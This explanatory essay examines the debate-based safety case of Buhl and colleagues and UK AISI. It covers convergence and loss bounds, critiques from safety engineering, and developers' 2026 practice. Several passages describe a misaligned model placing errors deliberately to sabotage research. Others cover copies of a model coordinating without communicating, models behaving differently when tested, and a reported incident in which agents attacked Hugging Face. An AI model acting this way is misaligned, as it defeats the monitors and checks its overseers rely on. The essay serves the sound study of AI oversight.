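Nobody can check the debaters' answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal procedure that expands every argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each final point. This procedure would take far too much computation to run. If every claim had ten subclaims and the argument went six levels deep, the judge would have to decide a million points. A single debate follows only one path through this tree of arguments. Good debaters can predict where each path leads, so the result of one path is evidence about the whole tree.

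A theorem shows that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, debate with a form of cross-examination lets a judge limited to polynomial time answer any question in NEXP. This class contains problems whose proposed solutions may take exponential time to check. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can use an obfuscated argument. Both sides know that such an argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it in a feasible amount of time.

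Prover–estimator debate is meant to make such arguments lose. One model breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other assigns a probability to each. Buhl and colleagues described the proof for this protocol as forthcoming. UK AISI's later list of research problems, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, includes experiments on the probabilistic debate protocols from a 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

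A proof of this kind would show that debate approximates the ideal procedure, but two more assumptions are needed before its answers count as correct. One is stability, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 independent steps to hold. If each step has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of 0.82, but at 0.96 per step it falls to 0.44, and a judge would probably reject it. Prover–estimator debate returns no answer to unstable questions. This is safe, but the protocol would be of little use if most important questions were unstable.

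The other assumption is that the ideal procedure produces true answers. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but systematic ones, such as the raters' preference for long answers, do not. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. They suggest testing judges on questions with known answers, in fields such as mathematics, though judges who do well there may do worse on questions without known answers.

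### Continued training in a low-stakes setting

The questions a system receives in deployment will differ from those in training, so Buhl and colleagues continue training it during deployment, with debates about every action and an update after every k actions. Following Paul Christiano, they call a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a little damage.

Let ρ be the most that a single decision can lose and T the total number of decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most of order

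ρ·k·√T.

Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of order ρ·k/√T. The table uses ρ = 1 and ignores constants.

| Decisions between updates, k | Total decisions, T | Bound on the total loss | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^8 | 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 10^8 | 10 million | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10^6 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10^6 | 1 million | 1 |

In the last row, the bound equals the total loss if every decision went as badly as possible, so it guarantees nothing. For the bound on average loss to stay the same, T has to grow in proportion to k², and a system with k = 1,000 would need 10^12 decisions to bring that bound down to 0.001.

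The bound may be too pessimistic about infrequent updates. For convex problems, standard online methods have a total loss of at most about (largest loss in a round) × √(number of rounds), relative to the best fixed choice. We can treat the k decisions between two updates as one round. There are then T/k rounds, each with a loss of at most ρ·k, so the total is of order

ρ·k·√(T/k) = ρ·√(k·T).

This calculation, which is not in the paper, lowers the average in the last row from 1 to about 0.03. Both versions still need a learning method with a √T guarantee, which current theory provides for convex problems but not for large language models.

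If training rewards some wrong answers, the loss has a second part. Buhl and colleagues give the bound

ρ·k·√T + ρ·ε′·T,

where ε′ is the error share at equilibrium. With ε′ = 0.01, the average in the first row rises from 0.001 to 0.011, and no amount of further use brings it below 0.01. More frequent updates would not help either, because they affect only the part that contains k.

The bound is useful only if ρ is small enough. If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ equals that total value, and the bound guarantees nothing from the start. Buhl and colleagues accept that their claims about continued training and tolerable errors both fail in such high-stakes settings. They raise the possibility of debating many candidate actions before the agent carries out any of them, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

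### Errors that a model could place deliberately

Standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as random draws from the data distribution. UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is a capable model that controls which inputs they occur on. The average-case bounds described earlier do not rule out this case.

Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as possible. They argue that effective sabotage would take at least Z bad actions in a single run, and that the error rate makes that many unlikely. To see how much the placement of errors matters, suppose that a run has 1,000 actions, Z is 5 and the error rate is 0.001.

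| Placement of errors | Runs with five or more, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent and random | about 4 |
| Five errors in each of 200 runs, none in the rest | 200 |

Both patterns average one error per run, so the expected number of errors does not distinguish them. By Markov's inequality, 200 is the maximum for any placement. A guarantee of at most one error in every run would rule out sabotage in this example, but a bound on the average does not provide that guarantee.

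Resetting the data centre makes it harder for one run to build on another. It is less effective against a rule that every copy of the model shares, such as making errors only on one research topic, because the copies can follow such a rule without communicating. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies might coordinate in this way.

Their other safeguard is to hold several debates about the final paper and accept it only if it passes all of them. If each debate independently had a 10% chance of missing a flaw, the chance of all five missing it in a set of five debates would be 1 in 100,000. But if the flaw exploits a weakness that all the judges share, they may all miss it. The benefit of repetition therefore depends on why the judges make mistakes, which can't be inferred from their error rate.

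A bound on errors also does not constrain which correct answer the model gives. Many programs can do the same job, and UK AISI warns that a misaligned system could choose one that works but creates an opportunity for later harm. This choice would not count as an error, so it could occur even if ε were zero.

### Criticism from safety engineering

The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most safety cases for advanced AI try to justify a release after development has finished. In established practice, the argument begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the aircraft did not crash in tests.

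Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards weak. AI researchers tend to concentrate on catastrophes, and it is often unclear whether a problem such as a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or before that. In one published example, a claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

The objection about timing applies only partly to the debate safety case, because that case includes claims about the training game, its outcome and continued training during use. A theorem about training would be evidence about development, which Feakins and colleagues want more of. Their objection about hazards applies more strongly, because Buhl and colleagues name three dangers (sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the data centre) but work through only the first. A risk assessment must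 also combine the probability of harm with its severity, and a convergence theorem can help only with the probability.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long had concerns about using them even on more modest software. Their doubt supports UK AISI's decision not to aim for full verification. But a convergence theorem faces the same difficulty whenever no one can check its assumptions, such as a PL constant or a global equilibrium, on a real network.

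### What developers relied on in 2026

OpenAI began putting safety cases into practice in the autumn of 2026, after a July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

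According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model inside or outside the company. They recommend reviewing training data so that models are not rewarded for cheating, isolating the models, keeping tamper-proof records and using monitors that can pause a run automatically. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists further headings, including approval by senior leaders, written dissents and investigations of incidents. None of these safeguards is a convergence theorem. Thezvi welcomes the list but does not think following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

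OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it relies heavily on security and isolation, and it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. A theorem about where training leads would be evidence of alignment, so this arrangement relies mostly on safeguards that such a theorem does not cover.

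OpenAI uses measurement for evidence about alignment itself, and its *How we measure alignment* describes three methods: fixed sets of tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. The company cannot put a model in every possible situation, and it regards how well these measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question. In one study, models that often engaged in "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising, since one might expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in use, so the tests helped show which model was better. But a safety case also needs the actual failure rate, and the difference between tests and real use shows that a test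 can misstate it.

Outside assessors will examine some of the evidence. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

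Apollo's question about incentives is similar to the debate safety case's claim that the game rewards correct answers, but Apollo will investigate it by examining training data, intermediate versions of models and records of changes to training. This can reveal a bad incentive in the actual data that a theorem about an idealised game would not cover, though it cannot prove that no undiscovered form of subversion would have earned a higher reward.
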